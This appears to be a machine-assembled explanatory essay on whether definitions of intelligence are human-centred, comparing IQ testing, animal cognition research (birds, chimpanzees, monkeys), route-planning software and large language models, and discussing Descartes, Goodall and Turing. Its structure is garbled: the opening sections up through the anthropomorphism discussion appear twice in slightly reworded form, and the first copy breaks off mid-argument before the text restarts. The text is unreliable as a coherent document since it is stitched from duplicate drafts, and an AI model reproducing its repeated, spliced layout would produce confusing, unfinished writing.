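# Human-centred and non-anthropocentric definitions of intelligence, and the comparison of AI systems with animals

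## What does "intelligence" mean, and when is a definition human-centred?

Intelligence is the everyday word for what makes someone good at learning, reasoning and solving problems. No definition of it is generally accepted. Most of the definitions in use started from observations of what clever people do well. That caused psychologists little trouble while they only wanted to test people. But biologists now ask how intelligent crows, octopuses and bees are, and computer scientists ask the same about their programs.

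A definition is human-centred, or anthropocentric, when it takes its list of abilities, its scale or its required inner workings from human beings. A non-anthropocentric definition aims to cover any system without using human beings as the reference.

Researchers in comparative cognition, the scientific study of mental capacities across species, cannot ask an animal what it was thinking, so they set it a problem, record what it does and infer the mental processes behind its behaviour. The debate about machine intelligence is now mostly about large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. An LLM is a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting a huge number of internal settings. Its developers train it to predict text, and usually train it further to follow instructions and to reason. Because it answers in ordinary language, anyone can give it a test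 written for people.

### Four definitions

*Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1994) describes intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes the ability to reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly, understand complex ideas, learn quickly and learn from experience. Gottfredson drafted the statement during the row over *The Bell Curve*, a book about intelligence and social class in the United States, and the *Wall Street Journal* printed it in December 1994 with the signatures of 52 professors. The word "mainstream" needs a small caveat, because Gottfredson invited 131 researchers to sign and 48 of the 100 who answered in time declined. Only 7 of those 48 declined because they thought the statement did not represent the mainstream, and most of the others had other reasons.

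In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered about seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers and looked for common features. The definitions commonly treated intelligence as a property of an individual agent dealing with an environment, related it to success at some goal, and made it depend on how well the agent copes when goals and environments change. Legg and Hutter summarised these features in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They regard learning and understanding as implied, since an agent without them would not succeed in many environments. They also have a mathematical version of the definition, which they call universal intelligence.

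Biologists tend to want a definition that fits organisms with no language and sometimes no brain. *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* (Levin, 2024) draws on the psychologist William James to define intelligence as the ability to reach the same goal by different means, and applies this to groups of cells that build or repair an organ under changed conditions. *Towards Establishing Criteria for the Ethical Analysis of Artificial Intelligence* summarises the view of the neuroscientist Gerhard Roth, who defines intelligence as behavioural flexibility plus the capacity to innovate, both serving the organism's own survival. By Roth's definition, single-celled organisms can have some intelligence.

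These definitions differ in substance, and they lead to different conclusions about LLMs. An LLM that drafts a good legal argument does well on several items of the 1994 list, and it does well by Legg and Hutter's definition to the extent that it can do many other things too. By Roth's definition it has little or no intelligence, because it is not a living thing keeping itself alive.

The US National Science Foundation funded a meeting on this difficulty, but the organisers had no solution either. In *NSF Workshop Report*, Gogola, Joyce and colleagues (2025) call the traditional focus on human cognition narrow and potentially biased, and adopt Legg and Hutter's sentence as a working definition "for the sake of coherence". Their table of definitions has rows for collective statements, psychologists and AI researchers but none for biologists, although the meeting was about octopuses, crows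 and bees.

### How psychologists measure intelligence in people

Intelligence is usually measured with a test battery, a set of different short tests that one person takes together. Familiar examples are the Wechsler tests and the Stanford-Binet. In *Intelligence*, a 1996 report for the American Psychological Association, Neisser, Boodoo and colleagues explain that a test-taker might give the meanings of words, complete a series of pictures or pick out the word that does not belong. Full batteries typically have 11 to 17 such tests, according to *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, which also looks for the same pattern of scores in birds.

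Testers then convert the total into an IQ. By convention the average person scores 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, is 15 points. In its simplest form the conversion is

IQ = 100 + 15 × (x − m) / s

where x is the person's raw score, m the average raw score of the comparison group and s that group's standard deviation. Someone one standard deviation above average gets 115, and about 95% of people fall between 70 and 130.

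An IQ score gives a person's position relative to a sample of other people. Unlike a length, it has no zero and no unit, so an IQ of 115 can't be interpreted without knowing who was in the sample. Test scores rose over the middle decades of the twentieth century, for reasons nobody has established, but when publishers reset the scale on a new sample, they set the average back to 100.

The other number psychologists care about is the general factor, or g. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on the others, even when the tests look unrelated. Factor analysis is a statistical method that works out how few underlying quantities could account for those correlations. It always finds one quantity common to all the tests, which is g. Deary, Cox and Hill (2021), in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, report that John Carroll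 reanalysed more than 400 studies and found g in every one, accounting for around 40% of the differences in people's performance. The rest comes from narrower abilities such as memory or speed, from skill at a particular test, and from luck on the day. The g from one set of tests also agrees closely with the g from a quite different set, so it is not just a product of which tests were chosen.

It is still unclear what g is. Neisser and colleagues list the proposals at the time, which included a mere statistical regularity, a kind of mental energy, abstract reasoning ability, and the processing speed of nerves. Twenty-five years later, Deary and colleagues still call the cause a mystery. Factor analysis, the method used to identify g, works on differences between people, so an ability that everyone had to the same degree would contribute nothing to g, however much intelligence it took. Ranking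 people against each other can therefore miss most of what distinguishes human intelligence from a crow's.

**Competence and performance.** Competence is the capacity a system has, and performance is how well it does on a particular test, which may not reflect that capacity. Neisser and colleagues describe a study in which Robert Serpell asked Zambian and English children to copy patterns. The Zambian children did better with wire, a material they knew well, the English children did better with pencil and paper, and both groups did equally well with clay. A tester who used only pencil and paper would have concluded that the English children were better at copying patterns. Familiarity with pencils is an auxiliary factor, which is something outside the ability being tested that affects whether a subject succeeds or fails.

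**Construct validity** is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Deary and colleagues point out that when Edwin Boring wrote in 1923 that "Intelligence is what the tests test," he meant it as a starting point before looking at the evidence. Critics of IQ testing like to quote the line as if psychologists had given up on the question of what intelligence is. In the considerable evidence gathered since, test scores at age 11 correlate with school examination results at 16 at up to 0.8 (1 would be perfect prediction), and they predict job performance and health more modestly.

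IQ tests also have gaps. The psychologist Howard Gardner has argued that paper tests miss spatial abilities such as finding one's way in a new town, and a study of expert racetrack bettors found that their skill did not correlate with their IQ. All of this evidence is about people, and it gives no reason to think that the same test measures the same ability in a parrot or an LLM.

### Content, scale and mechanism

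A definition can be human-centred in its content (which abilities count), its scale (whether humans are the standard or the top) and its mechanism (whether the task must be done the way people do it). These are independent, and arguments about "anthropocentrism" often go wrong because one side means content and the other means mechanism. Navigation is a good test case because a bird, a person and a computer program can all do it, by very different means.

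*Revisiting Perdeck's massive avian migration experiments debunks alternative social interpretations* sets out the general view that a young songbird follows an inherited programme on its first autumn migration. The bird flies in one compass direction for a roughly set time, then in another, and an internal yearly clock controls the timing. After that first journey, it also uses what it has learned, such as landmarks, smells and local features of the Earth's magnetic field.

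London taxi drivers know more than 26,000 streets. Fernandez Velasco, Griesbauer and Brunec (2025), in *Expert navigators deploy rational complexity-based decision precaching for large-scale real-world planning*, studied how they plan a route street by street. The drivers plan the hardest parts first and fill in the rest around them.

The program is a route planner that uses contraction hierarchies. Before it receives any requests, it ranks the junctions in the road network by importance and removes them one at a time, least important first, adding a shortcut wherever a shortest path ran through the removed junction. To find a route, it searches from both the start and the destination, moving only to higher-ranked junctions. *A Survey of Shortest-Path Algorithms* (2017) describes a version that finds routes across a continent while visiting only a few hundred junctions.

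The taxi driver plainly qualifies under the 1994 list, having learned the city and planned the trip. The program plans but does not learn, and the young bird on its first journey, if the general view is right, does neither. That alone does not make the list human-centred. Gogola and colleagues, who criticise human-centred definitions, also describe migration patterns as largely innate, and they look for intelligence in how birds adjust around those patterns, for instance by changing where they feed or nest. They leave migration out because it is inflexible, and that reason would apply equally to an inflexible human habit.

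A better sign of human-centred content is an ability left out only because people lack it. *Migratory birds can extract positional information from magnetic inclination and magnetic declination* reports that some migratory birds can work out where they are from two properties of the magnetic field, its dip and the angle between magnetic and true north. No IQ battery tests this ability because it never came up, not because anyone decided to exclude it.

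**Scale.** IQ ranks the taxi driver among other people but doesn't rank the bird or the program. The usual workaround is to compare an animal with a child of some age. Noema's *Rethinking Intelligence In A More-Than-Human World* describes this as the explicit way of making humans the measure of animals. The implicit way, which is a matter of content, is to choose tasks that suit human strengths. Even the archaeologists Desmond and Haslam, who argue in *What is intelligent life?* that intelligence is a label humans pin on the traits that made humans successful, write in the same essay that African grey parrots "have the smarts of a human child".

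Putting expert humans at the top of the scale causes a different problem, since nothing can then score above them. On a test of London streets, a route planner that beats every driver would get the same full marks as the best driver. The songbird would get zero on that test, but nearly every human would get zero on a test of reaching an unfamiliar wintering ground with no map or instruments.

**Mechanism.** Even if all three arrive, someone might say that only the driver showed intelligence, because only the driver thought about it. Desmond and Haslam describe this reaction to ants. People look clever when they choose a good course of action by imagining the results, but ants that reach the same result through fixed responses to pheromones seem not to count as clever.

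The requirement is hard to state because it depends on the level of detail at which the driver and the program are compared. At the level of neurons and silicon, they have nothing in common. One level up, they are similar, because both give a few critical points special treatment and fill in the ordinary streets afterwards. University of York's *London cabbies' planning strategies could help inform future of AI* (2025) contrasts the drivers with a satnav that "calculates every possible route". That would be a big difference if it were true of satnavs in general, but some routing methods, such as contraction hierarchies, are designed to avoid doing this.

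A requirement about mechanism need not be human-centred. Levin's definition requires that a system can switch to another means when the first fails, and a salamander or a clump of cells might meet this. A bird that knew only which direction to fly and for how long would fail the requirement if someone carried it off course, because it could not correct for the move. An older bird that can use landmarks is more likely to meet it.

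Here is how the definitions come out, going by their wording:

| | Content | Scale | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 statement (Gottfredson) | Abilities familiar from people | None in the definition; the statement then endorses IQ | Open |
| IQ score | Abilities that fit a test session and vary between people | The human population | Open: only the answers count |
| Legg and Hutter | Any goal | No human reference point | Open |
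| Levin | Any goal | No human reference point | Must have more than one means available |

In an earlier paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) explain that they derived their measure for machines by extracting the essential features of well-known definitions of *human* intelligence. A definition that starts from humans can still apply to everything, just as the metre was first based on the size of the Earth but can be used to measure lengths anywhere. The wording alone cannot settle whether anything specifically human remains in the measure.

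### Anthropomorphism and its opposite

Anthropocentrism means using humans as the standard for judging other things, while anthropomorphism means crediting a particular animal or machine with human traits without sufficient evidence. The two can occur separately. For example, a researcher who concludes from a vocabulary test that a bird is unintelligent is being anthropocentric but not anthropomorphic.

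Dewey's *Anthropomorphism & Anthropectomy as Friendly Competitors* gives the example of a rhesus monkey that bares its teeth at another in what looks like a smile. In a person, this would usually mean happiness. But the monkey then retreats and ends the encounter, which a happy monkey presumably would not do. The accepted explanation is that the expression signals submission.

The opposite mistake is withholding human traits from an animal that has them. Andrews and Huss (2014), in *Anthropomorphism, anthropectomy, and the null hypothesis*, call it anthropectomy, from Greek words for "human" and "cutting out". Many scientists consider it the safer mistake. Morgan's Canon, the oldest rule in the field, fits this view because it forbids explaining an animal's action by a higher mental process if a lower one will do. One defence of the rule is that it counteracts people's tendency to see minds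 everywhere. Dewey doubts that trained psychologists have this tendency, and they may well have the opposite one.

There is also a statistical argument for caution, which Andrews and Huss criticise in *Assumptions in animal cognition research*. An experiment starts from a null hypothesis, a default assumption that the data may overturn. In animal research the default is almost always that the animal lacks the trait being studied. Psychology students learn that wrongly overturning the default (a Type I error) is worse than wrongly leaving it in place (a Type II error). So anthropomorphism seems worse than anthropectomy.

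Andrews and Huss reply that this argument relies on two meanings of "leaving it in place". On the first, the researcher has not shown the trait to be present and claims nothing further. That is a milder error, but it is not anthropectomy, which is the claim that the trait is absent. The method also does not require absence to be the default. On the second, the researcher accepts that the animal lacks the trait, and this claim is as false as the anthropomorphic one.

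I find the logic hard to fault as far as it goes, but a sceptic who really does keep quiet escapes it.

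## What does "intelligence" mean, and when is a definition human-centred?

Intelligence is the everyday word for what makes someone good at learning, reasoning and solving problems. There is no generally agreed definition. Most of the definitions in use began as descriptions of what clever people do well. That caused psychologists little trouble while they wanted to test only people. But biologists now ask how intelligent crows, octopuses and bees are, and computer scientists ask the same about their programs.

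A definition is human-centred, or anthropocentric, when it takes its list of abilities, its scale or its required inner workings from humans. A non-anthropocentric definition has to apply to any system without using humans as the reference.

Comparative cognition is the scientific study of mental capacities across species. Its researchers cannot ask an animal what it was thinking, so they give it a problem, record what it does and infer the mental processes behind its behaviour. Much of the argument about machine intelligence now concerns large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. An LLM is a neural network, a program with a huge number of internal settings that training adjusts. Its developers train it to predict text, and usually train it further to follow instructions and to reason. Because it answers in ordinary language, anyone can give it a written test designed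 for people.

### Four definitions

*Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1994), a statement signed by 52 professors and printed in the *Wall Street Journal* in December 1994, describes intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, learning quickly and learning from experience. Gottfredson drafted it during the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, a book about intelligence and social class in the United States. The word "mainstream" needs a small caveat, because Gottfredson invited 131 researchers to sign and 48 of the 100 who answered in time declined. Only 7 of the 48 declined because they thought the statement did not represent the mainstream; 11 did not know whether it did, and 30 had other reasons.

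In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered about seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers and looked for common features. They found that intelligence belongs to an individual agent interacting with an environment, that it is related to success at some goal, and that it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They summarised these features as "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The definition does not mention learning or understanding because they regard both as implied, since an agent without them would struggle to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They also have a mathematical version, which they call universal intelligence.

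Biologists tend to want a definition of intelligence that fits creatures with no language and sometimes no brain. In *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body*, Levin (2024) draws on the psychologist William James to define intelligence as the ability to reach the same goal by different means, and applies this to groups of cells that build or repair an organ under changed conditions. The neuroscientist Gerhard Roth, whose view is summarised in *Towards Establishing Criteria for the Ethical Analysis of Artificial Intelligence*, defines it as behavioural flexibility plus the capacity to innovate, both serving the organism's own survival. Single-celled organisms can have some intelligence in this sense.

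These definitions differ in substance, so an LLM can rate highly by one and poorly by another. An LLM that drafts a good legal argument does well on several items of the 1994 list, and it does well by Legg and Hutter's definition to the extent that it can do many other things too. By Roth's definition it has little or no intelligence, because it is not a living thing keeping itself alive.

Participants at a 2023 meeting hosted by the US National Science Foundation discussed this difficulty but did not settle it either. Gogola, Joyce and colleagues (2025), in *NSF Workshop Report*, call the traditional focus on human cognition narrow and potentially biased, and adopt Legg and Hutter's sentence as a working definition "for the sake of coherence". Their table of definitions has rows for collective statements, psychologists and AI researchers but none for biologists, even though the meeting was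 about octopuses, crows and bees.

### How psychologists measure intelligence in people

Intelligence is usually measured with a test battery, a set of different short tests that one person takes together, such as the familiar Wechsler tests and Stanford-Binet. According to *Intelligence*, a 1996 report by Neisser, Boodoo and colleagues for the American Psychological Association, a test-taker might give the meanings of words, complete a series of pictures or pick out the word that does not belong. Full batteries typically have 11 to 17 such measures, according to *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, which looks for a pattern in the birds' scores similar to the one in people's.

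Testers then convert the total into an IQ. By convention the average person scores 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, is 15 points. In its simplest form the conversion is

IQ = 100 + 15 × (x − m) / s

where x is the person's raw score, m the average raw score of the comparison group and s that group's standard deviation. Someone one standard deviation above average gets 115, and about 95% of people fall between 70 and 130.

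An IQ score shows where a person stands relative to a reference group. It has no unit in the way that a length has, so an IQ of 115 can't be interpreted without knowing who was in the group. Test scores rose over the middle decades of the twentieth century, for reasons nobody has established, but publishers set the average back to 100 whenever they rescale a test on a new sample.

The other number psychologists care about is the general factor, or g. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even seemingly unrelated ones. Researchers use a statistical method called factor analysis to work out how few underlying quantities could account for these correlations. They consistently find one quantity common to all the tests, which they call g. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) reports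 that John Carroll reanalysed more than 400 studies and found g in every one, accounting for around 40% of the differences in people's performance. The rest comes from narrower abilities such as memory or speed, skill at a particular test, and luck on the day. The g measured by one set of tests also agrees closely with the g measured by a quite different set, so it depends little on which tests are chosen.

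Researchers have not settled what g is. Neisser and colleagues list the candidates of their day: a mere statistical regularity, a kind of mental energy, abstract reasoning ability, and the processing speed of nerves. Twenty-five years later, Deary and colleagues still call the cause a mystery. Factor analysis, which is used to derive g, works on differences between people, so an ability that everyone had to the same degree would contribute nothing to g, however much intelligence it required. Ranking humans against each other can therefore miss most of what distinguishes a human from a crow.

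A low test score does not always mean that the subject lacks the ability. Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, the capacity a system has, from performance, how well it does on a particular test. Neisser and colleagues describe a study in which Robert Serpell asked Zambian and English children to copy patterns. The Zambian children did better with wire, a material they knew well, and the English children did better with pencil and paper. The two groups did equally well with clay. A tester who used only pencil and paper would have concluded that the English children were better at copying patterns. Unfamiliarity with pencils is an auxiliary factor, something outside the ability being tested that makes a subject fail.

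Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. In 1923, Edwin Boring wrote that "Intelligence is what the tests test." Deary and colleagues point out that he meant this as a starting point before looking at the evidence, though critics of IQ testing like to quote it as if psychologists had given up on defining intelligence. Considerable evidence has accumulated since then. Scores at age 11 correlate with school examination results at 16 at up to 0.8, where 1 would be perfect prediction, and they predict job performance and health more modestly.

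The psychologist Howard Gardner has argued, however, that paper tests miss spatial abilities such as finding one's way in a new town, and a study of expert racetrack bettors found no correlation between their skill and their IQ. All of this evidence is about people. It gives no reason to think that the same test measures the same ability in a parrot or an LLM, which would have to be established separately.

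### Content, scale and mechanism

A definition can be human-centred in its content (which abilities count), in its scale (whether humans are the standard or the top) and in its mechanism (whether a system must do the work the way people do it). A definition can be human-centred in one of these ways without the others, and arguments about anthropocentrism easily go wrong when one side means content and the other means mechanism. Navigation is a good test case because a bird, a person and a computer program can all do it, by very different means.

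*Revisiting Perdeck's massive avian migration experiments debunks alternative social interpretations* sets out the general view that a young songbird on its first autumn migration follows an inherited programme, flying in one compass direction for a roughly set time and then in another, with an internal yearly clock controlling the timing. After that first journey, it also uses what it has learned, such as landmarks, smells and local features of the Earth's magnetic field.

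London taxi drivers know more than 26,000 streets. In *Expert navigators deploy rational complexity-based decision precaching for large-scale real-world planning*, Fernandez Velasco, Griesbauer and Brunec (2025) studied how these drivers plan a route street by street. They found that the drivers plan the hardest parts first and fill in the rest around them.

The program is a route planner that uses contraction hierarchies and treats the map as a network of junctions. Before anyone asks for a route, it ranks the junctions by importance and removes them one at a time, least important first, adding a shortcut wherever a shortest path ran through the removed junction. For each request, it searches from both the start and the destination, moving only to higher-ranked junctions. *A Survey of Shortest-Path Algorithms* (2017) describes a version that finds routes across a continent while visiting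 only a few hundred junctions.

The taxi driver plainly qualifies under the 1994 list, having learned the city and planned the trip. The program plans but does not learn, and the young bird on its first journey, if the general view is right, does neither. This result does not by itself make the list's content human-centred. Gogola and colleagues, who are critical of human-centred definitions, also describe migration patterns as largely innate, and they look for intelligence in how birds adjust their behaviour around those patterns, for instance by changing where they feed or nest. They leave migration out because it is inflexible, and that reason would apply equally to an inflexible human habit.

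A better sign of human-centred content is a list of abilities that omits one only because people lack it. *Migratory birds can extract positional information from magnetic inclination and magnetic declination* reports that some migratory birds can work out where they are from the dip of the Earth's magnetic field and the angle between magnetic and true north. The standard IQ batteries have no item for this ability because it never came up, not because anyone decided to exclude it.

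An IQ score ranks the taxi driver against other people, so its scale has no place for the bird or the program. The usual workaround is to compare an animal with a child. Noema's *Rethinking Intelligence In A More-Than-Human World* describes this as the explicit way of making humans the measure of animals. The implicit way, which concerns content rather than scale, is to choose tasks that suit human strengths. Comparisons with humans are hard to avoid. The archaeologists Desmond and Haslam argue in *What is intelligent life?* that intelligence is a label humans give to the traits that made humans successful, yet they also write there that African grey parrots "have the smarts of a human child".

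Putting expert humans at the top of the scale means nothing can score above them. A route planner that beats every driver would get the same score as the best driver. The choice of test also matters, since the songbird would score zero on London streets, and nearly every human would score zero on reaching an unfamiliar wintering ground without a map or instruments.

Now suppose all three arrive. Someone might still say that only the driver showed intelligence, because only the driver thought about it. That is a requirement about mechanism. Desmond and Haslam describe this reaction to ants. People look clever when they choose a good course of action by imagining the results, but when ants reach the same result through fixed responses to pheromones, it seems not to count.

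The requirement is hard to state because it depends on the level at which the driver and the program are compared. Neurons and silicon have little in common, but one level up, both the driver and the program give a few critical points special treatment and fill in the ordinary streets afterwards. University of York's *London cabbies’ planning strategies could help inform future of AI* (2025) contrasts the drivers with a satnav that "calculates every possible route". That would be a big difference if it held for satnavs in general, but contraction hierarchies, a route-planning method, are designed to avoid calculating every route.

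A requirement about mechanism need not be human-centred either. Levin requires that a system have another means available when the first one fails, and a clump of cells might meet that requirement. A bird that knew only which direction to fly and for how long would fail it if someone carried it off course, because it could not correct its route. An older bird that can use landmarks has a better chance of meeting it.

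Going by their wording, the definitions come out like this:

| | Content | Scale | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1994 statement | Abilities familiar from people | None in the definition itself; the signatories separately endorse IQ | Open |
| An IQ score | Abilities that fit a test session and vary between people | The human population | Open: only the answers count |
| Achieving goals in a wide range of environments | Any goal | No human reference point | Open |
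| Reaching the same goal by different means | Any goal | No human reference point | More than one means available |

Legg and Hutter's definition appears free of human-centredness in all three columns, but it derives from definitions of human intelligence. In an earlier paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) explain that they developed their measure for machines by extracting the essential features of well-known definitions of *human* intelligence. That origin does not disqualify the definition, just as the metre works on Mars even though it was first defined as a fraction of the Earth's circumference. The definition may still contain something specifically human, however, and its wording alone cannot settle whether it does.

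### Anthropomorphism and its opposite

Anthropocentrism means judging other beings by a human standard. Anthropomorphism is crediting a particular animal or machine with human traits without sufficient evidence. They can occur separately. For example, a researcher who gives a bird a vocabulary test and concludes that it is stupid is being anthropocentric but not anthropomorphic.

Dewey, in *Anthropomorphism & Anthropectomy as Friendly Competitors*, gives the example of one rhesus monkey smiling at another, which researchers now accept is a signal of submission. In a person, a smile would usually mean happiness, but the smiling monkey then retreats and ends the encounter, which a happy monkey presumably would not do.

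The opposite mistake is withholding human traits from an animal that has them. Andrews and Huss (2014), in *Anthropomorphism, anthropectomy, and the null hypothesis*, call it anthropectomy, from Greek words for "human" and "to cut out". Many scientists consider it the safer mistake. Morgan's Canon, the oldest rule in the field, has the same bias. Under it, scientists should never explain an action by a higher mental process if a lower one will do. Young male primates, for instance, avoid the gaze of dominant males while mating. They may associate that gaze with beatings, or they may understand that a male who sees them will attack. Both explanations tend to fit the data, so under the Canon scientists should choose the association. One defence of the rule is that it counteracts people's tendency to see human qualities everywhere. Dewey doubts that trained psychologists have this tendency,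 and they may well be inclined to deny those qualities already.

In *Assumptions in animal cognition research*, Andrews and Huss also criticise a statistical argument for caution. An experiment starts from a null hypothesis, a default assumption that the data may overturn. In animal research, the default is almost always that the animal lacks the trait. Psychology students learn that wrongly rejecting the default (a Type I error) is worse than wrongly keeping it (a Type II error). So it seems to follow that anthropomorphism is worse than anthropectomy.

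They reply that "leaving it in place" can mean two things. It can mean that the researcher has not shown the trait to be present and claims nothing more. That is a milder error, but it is not anthropectomy, which is the positive claim that the trait is absent, and nothing in the method makes absence the natural default. It can also mean accepting that the animal lacks the trait, in which case the researcher's claim is as false as the anthropomorphic one.

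This argument does not apply to a sceptic who withholds judgement. Andrews and Huss say that the sceptics they have in mind do not withhold it, and quote a 2008 paper on the human ability to reinterpret the world in symbols: "Nonhuman animals didn't (and still don't) get it." They also limit their conclusion to evidential reasons, so someone could still have practical reasons for fearing one error more than the other.

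Both mistakes are easy to make about migrating birds. Saying that a young songbird on its first migration remembers the way south is anthropomorphic, because it has never been there. Saying that migrating birds navigate by instinct alone is anthropectic, because experienced birds use what they have learned. The facts about first-time migrants are in dispute. *Revisiting Perdeck's experiments* treats it as the general view that they follow an inherited programme, while *Do first-time avian migrants know where they are going* argues that many young birds may have an inborn sense of the magnetic and daylight conditions to expect along the route, and may adjust when they find themselves off schedule.

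## Are human-centred definitions self-serving?

Andrews and Huss explain how a careful scientist can end up wrongly denying an animal a human trait. There is also a less polite explanation, which is that people set the tests so that people win. As an argument, it goes like this:

1. People chose the criteria for intelligence because people meet them.
2. When an animal or a machine met one of the criteria, people changed it.
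3. So the criteria protect human status, and a verdict that some animal or machine lacks intelligence is worth little.

Step 1 alone shows only that a definition is human-centred. In *Intelligence in Light of Perspectivalism*, Hoffmann (2022) complains that much research on intelligence is biased by using humans as a yardstick, yet also remarks that a dog's sense of smell is not intelligence. That exclusion is probably fair, because sharp eyesight doesn't count as intelligence in people either. A definition is self-serving only if someone changes it to exclude others, so the charge depends on step 2 and on there being no better explanation for the changes.

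### Descartes's two tests

In *A Discourse on Method* (1637), Descartes proposed two tests that would expose a machine built to look and move like a person. The first was speech. A machine might utter words, and might even cry out that it was hurt when touched in a certain place, but it could not arrange words flexibly enough to reply sensibly to whatever people said to it. The second was generality. A machine might do many things as well as any person, or better, but it would fail at others, because it needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action, whereas reason is a "universal instrument" that works on any occasion.

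Descartes then used the same tests on animals. Magpies and parrots pronounce words without showing that they understand them, while people born deaf and mute invent signs and make themselves understood. Animals that outdo people at one task show no skill at many others. He concluded that animals work like clocks, which also keep time better than people do.

Descartes's motive fits the charge of self-serving definitions very well. He wrote that, apart from denying God, no error does more to lead weak minds away from virtue than the belief that animals have souls like ours, because people would then have no more to hope for or fear after death than flies and ants. But his tests are fairly fair-minded. He set the speech test at a level that "men of the lowest grade of intellect" can reach, and he predicted that machines would fail it three centuries before anyone could check.

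Descartes's clock argument is worse. He says that if beating people at some task showed reason, animals would have more reason than any of us and would surpass us in everything. That follows only if reason is one general quantity. An animal could have a little reason of a narrow kind, but Descartes insists that animals have none. He takes doing worse than people as a sign that an animal lacks reason, and doing better as a sign that it works mechanically, like a clock, so no result could count as evidence that an animal has reason.

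Descartes's reasoning about the parts of machines turned out to be wrong, because a computer can perform any number of different actions with the same parts by changing its program. LLMs now reply sensibly to most of what people type to them, so anyone who accepts the speech test as Descartes wrote it ought to say that they pass. Whether LLMs are general is still disputed, although a 2026 article in *Nature* argues that they already have general intelligence.

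### Man the toolmaker

Jane Goodall recalled hearing from her schooldays onwards that the best definition of a human being was "man the tool-maker", in a passage reprinted in the Jane Goodall Institute's *How a Woman Changed the Definition of Man*. The idea goes back at least to 1875, when Colonel A. Lane Fox, president of the Anthropological Institute, called it "clear, defined, and unassailable" in a speech quoted in the Institute's *How Jane Changed Science Forever* (2026). Lane Fox knew that apes throw sticks and stones and crack nuts with them, but he said there was no evidence that an ape ever picks special forms for special uses. He may have chosen toolmaking as the dividing line because apes were already known to use tools, or he may simply have thought it the important difference.

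Goodall's field note for 6 November 1960 describes two male chimpanzees at a termite hill at Gombe, in what is now Tanzania. One pushed a straw into the ground, drew it out covered in termites and picked them off with its lips. Lane Fox would have allowed this tool use, but Goodall also saw chimpanzees make tools, which contradicted his view. According to Washington State University's *Meeting the Chimps*, in October that year she saw two chimpanzees, David Greybeard and Goliath, strip the leaves off twigs before fishing for termites with them. Louis Leakey, the palaeontologist who had hired her, replied, "Now we must redefine tool, redefine Man, or accept chimpanzees as humans."

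After chimpanzees were seen making tools, scientists dropped the definition of human beings as the animal that makes tools, rather than accept chimpanzees as humans. This looks self-serving, but they did not decide that stripping a twig takes no intelligence, and the chimpanzees' reputation rose. The definition was also a poor one, since a person who has never made a tool is still a person, and chimpanzees are a separate species however many tools they make.

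Researchers' next step is more suspicious. *The Anthropocentric Bias in Animal Cognition* (Scotto, 2024) describes a circular pattern: when a supposedly unique human trait turns up in another species, the people looking for uniqueness start looking for a different trait instead of asking which other species have the first one. *Darwin's mistake* (Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli, 2008) lists things that humans alone do, beginning with building fires and wheels and including using maps and teaching. The list does not include making tools.

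Scotto asks why nobody looks for what makes the jaguar or the condor unique in the same way. Part of the answer is that the researchers are human, and being curious about oneself is different from defending one's rank. Specific claims of human uniqueness can also be tested. Goodall refuted the claim that only humans make tools when she observed chimpanzees making them. The vaguer belief that something sets humans apart is the problem, because if each refutation only starts a search for another candidate, no evidence from animals can count against the belief.

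### The imitation game and the AI effect

Turing (1950) faced the same problem with machines in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He thought that answering "Can machines think?" by the ordinary use of the words would mean settling it with an opinion poll, which he considered absurd, so he replaced the question with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's place, and the new question is whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before.

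Turing's imitation game is plainly human-centred. He recognised that a machine might do something that deserved to be called thinking but lose the game because its thinking was very different from what people do. He called this a strong objection, but one that need not trouble anybody if a machine does play the game well. So he meant success to count in the machine's favour, but did not mean failure to count against it. Most of the damage from human-centred tests comes from treating failure as proof that intelligence is absent, so they do much less harm when people count only success as evidence.

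Turing also listed nine objections to the idea of thinking machines. One, which he called the "heads in the sand" objection, was that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they cannot. He suspected that few people put it so openly but that it affects most who consider the question. He thought people like to believe that humanity is superior, especially intellectuals, because they value thinking most. He considered the argument too insubstantial to need refuting and suggested that consolation would be more appropriate. This dismissal is fair, because dreading that machines might think is no evidence that they cannot. But he still answered the other eight objections one by one, while critics who call human-centred definitions self-serving do not always answer the arguments for them.

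Alan Turing predicted that by about the year 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute games in which each judge talked to a person and a program at once. When GPT-4.5 was told to act like a particular kind of person, the judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. Many people now say that this shows only skill at imitation, and some of them can point to objections made long before the result. In 1981, for example, the philosopher Ned Block argued that a machine could in principle pass by looking up stored replies.

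AI researchers use the term "AI effect" for the habit of no longer counting a task as intelligent once a machine does it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler summed it up by saying that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Chess is the standard example. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three founders of AI, wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent.

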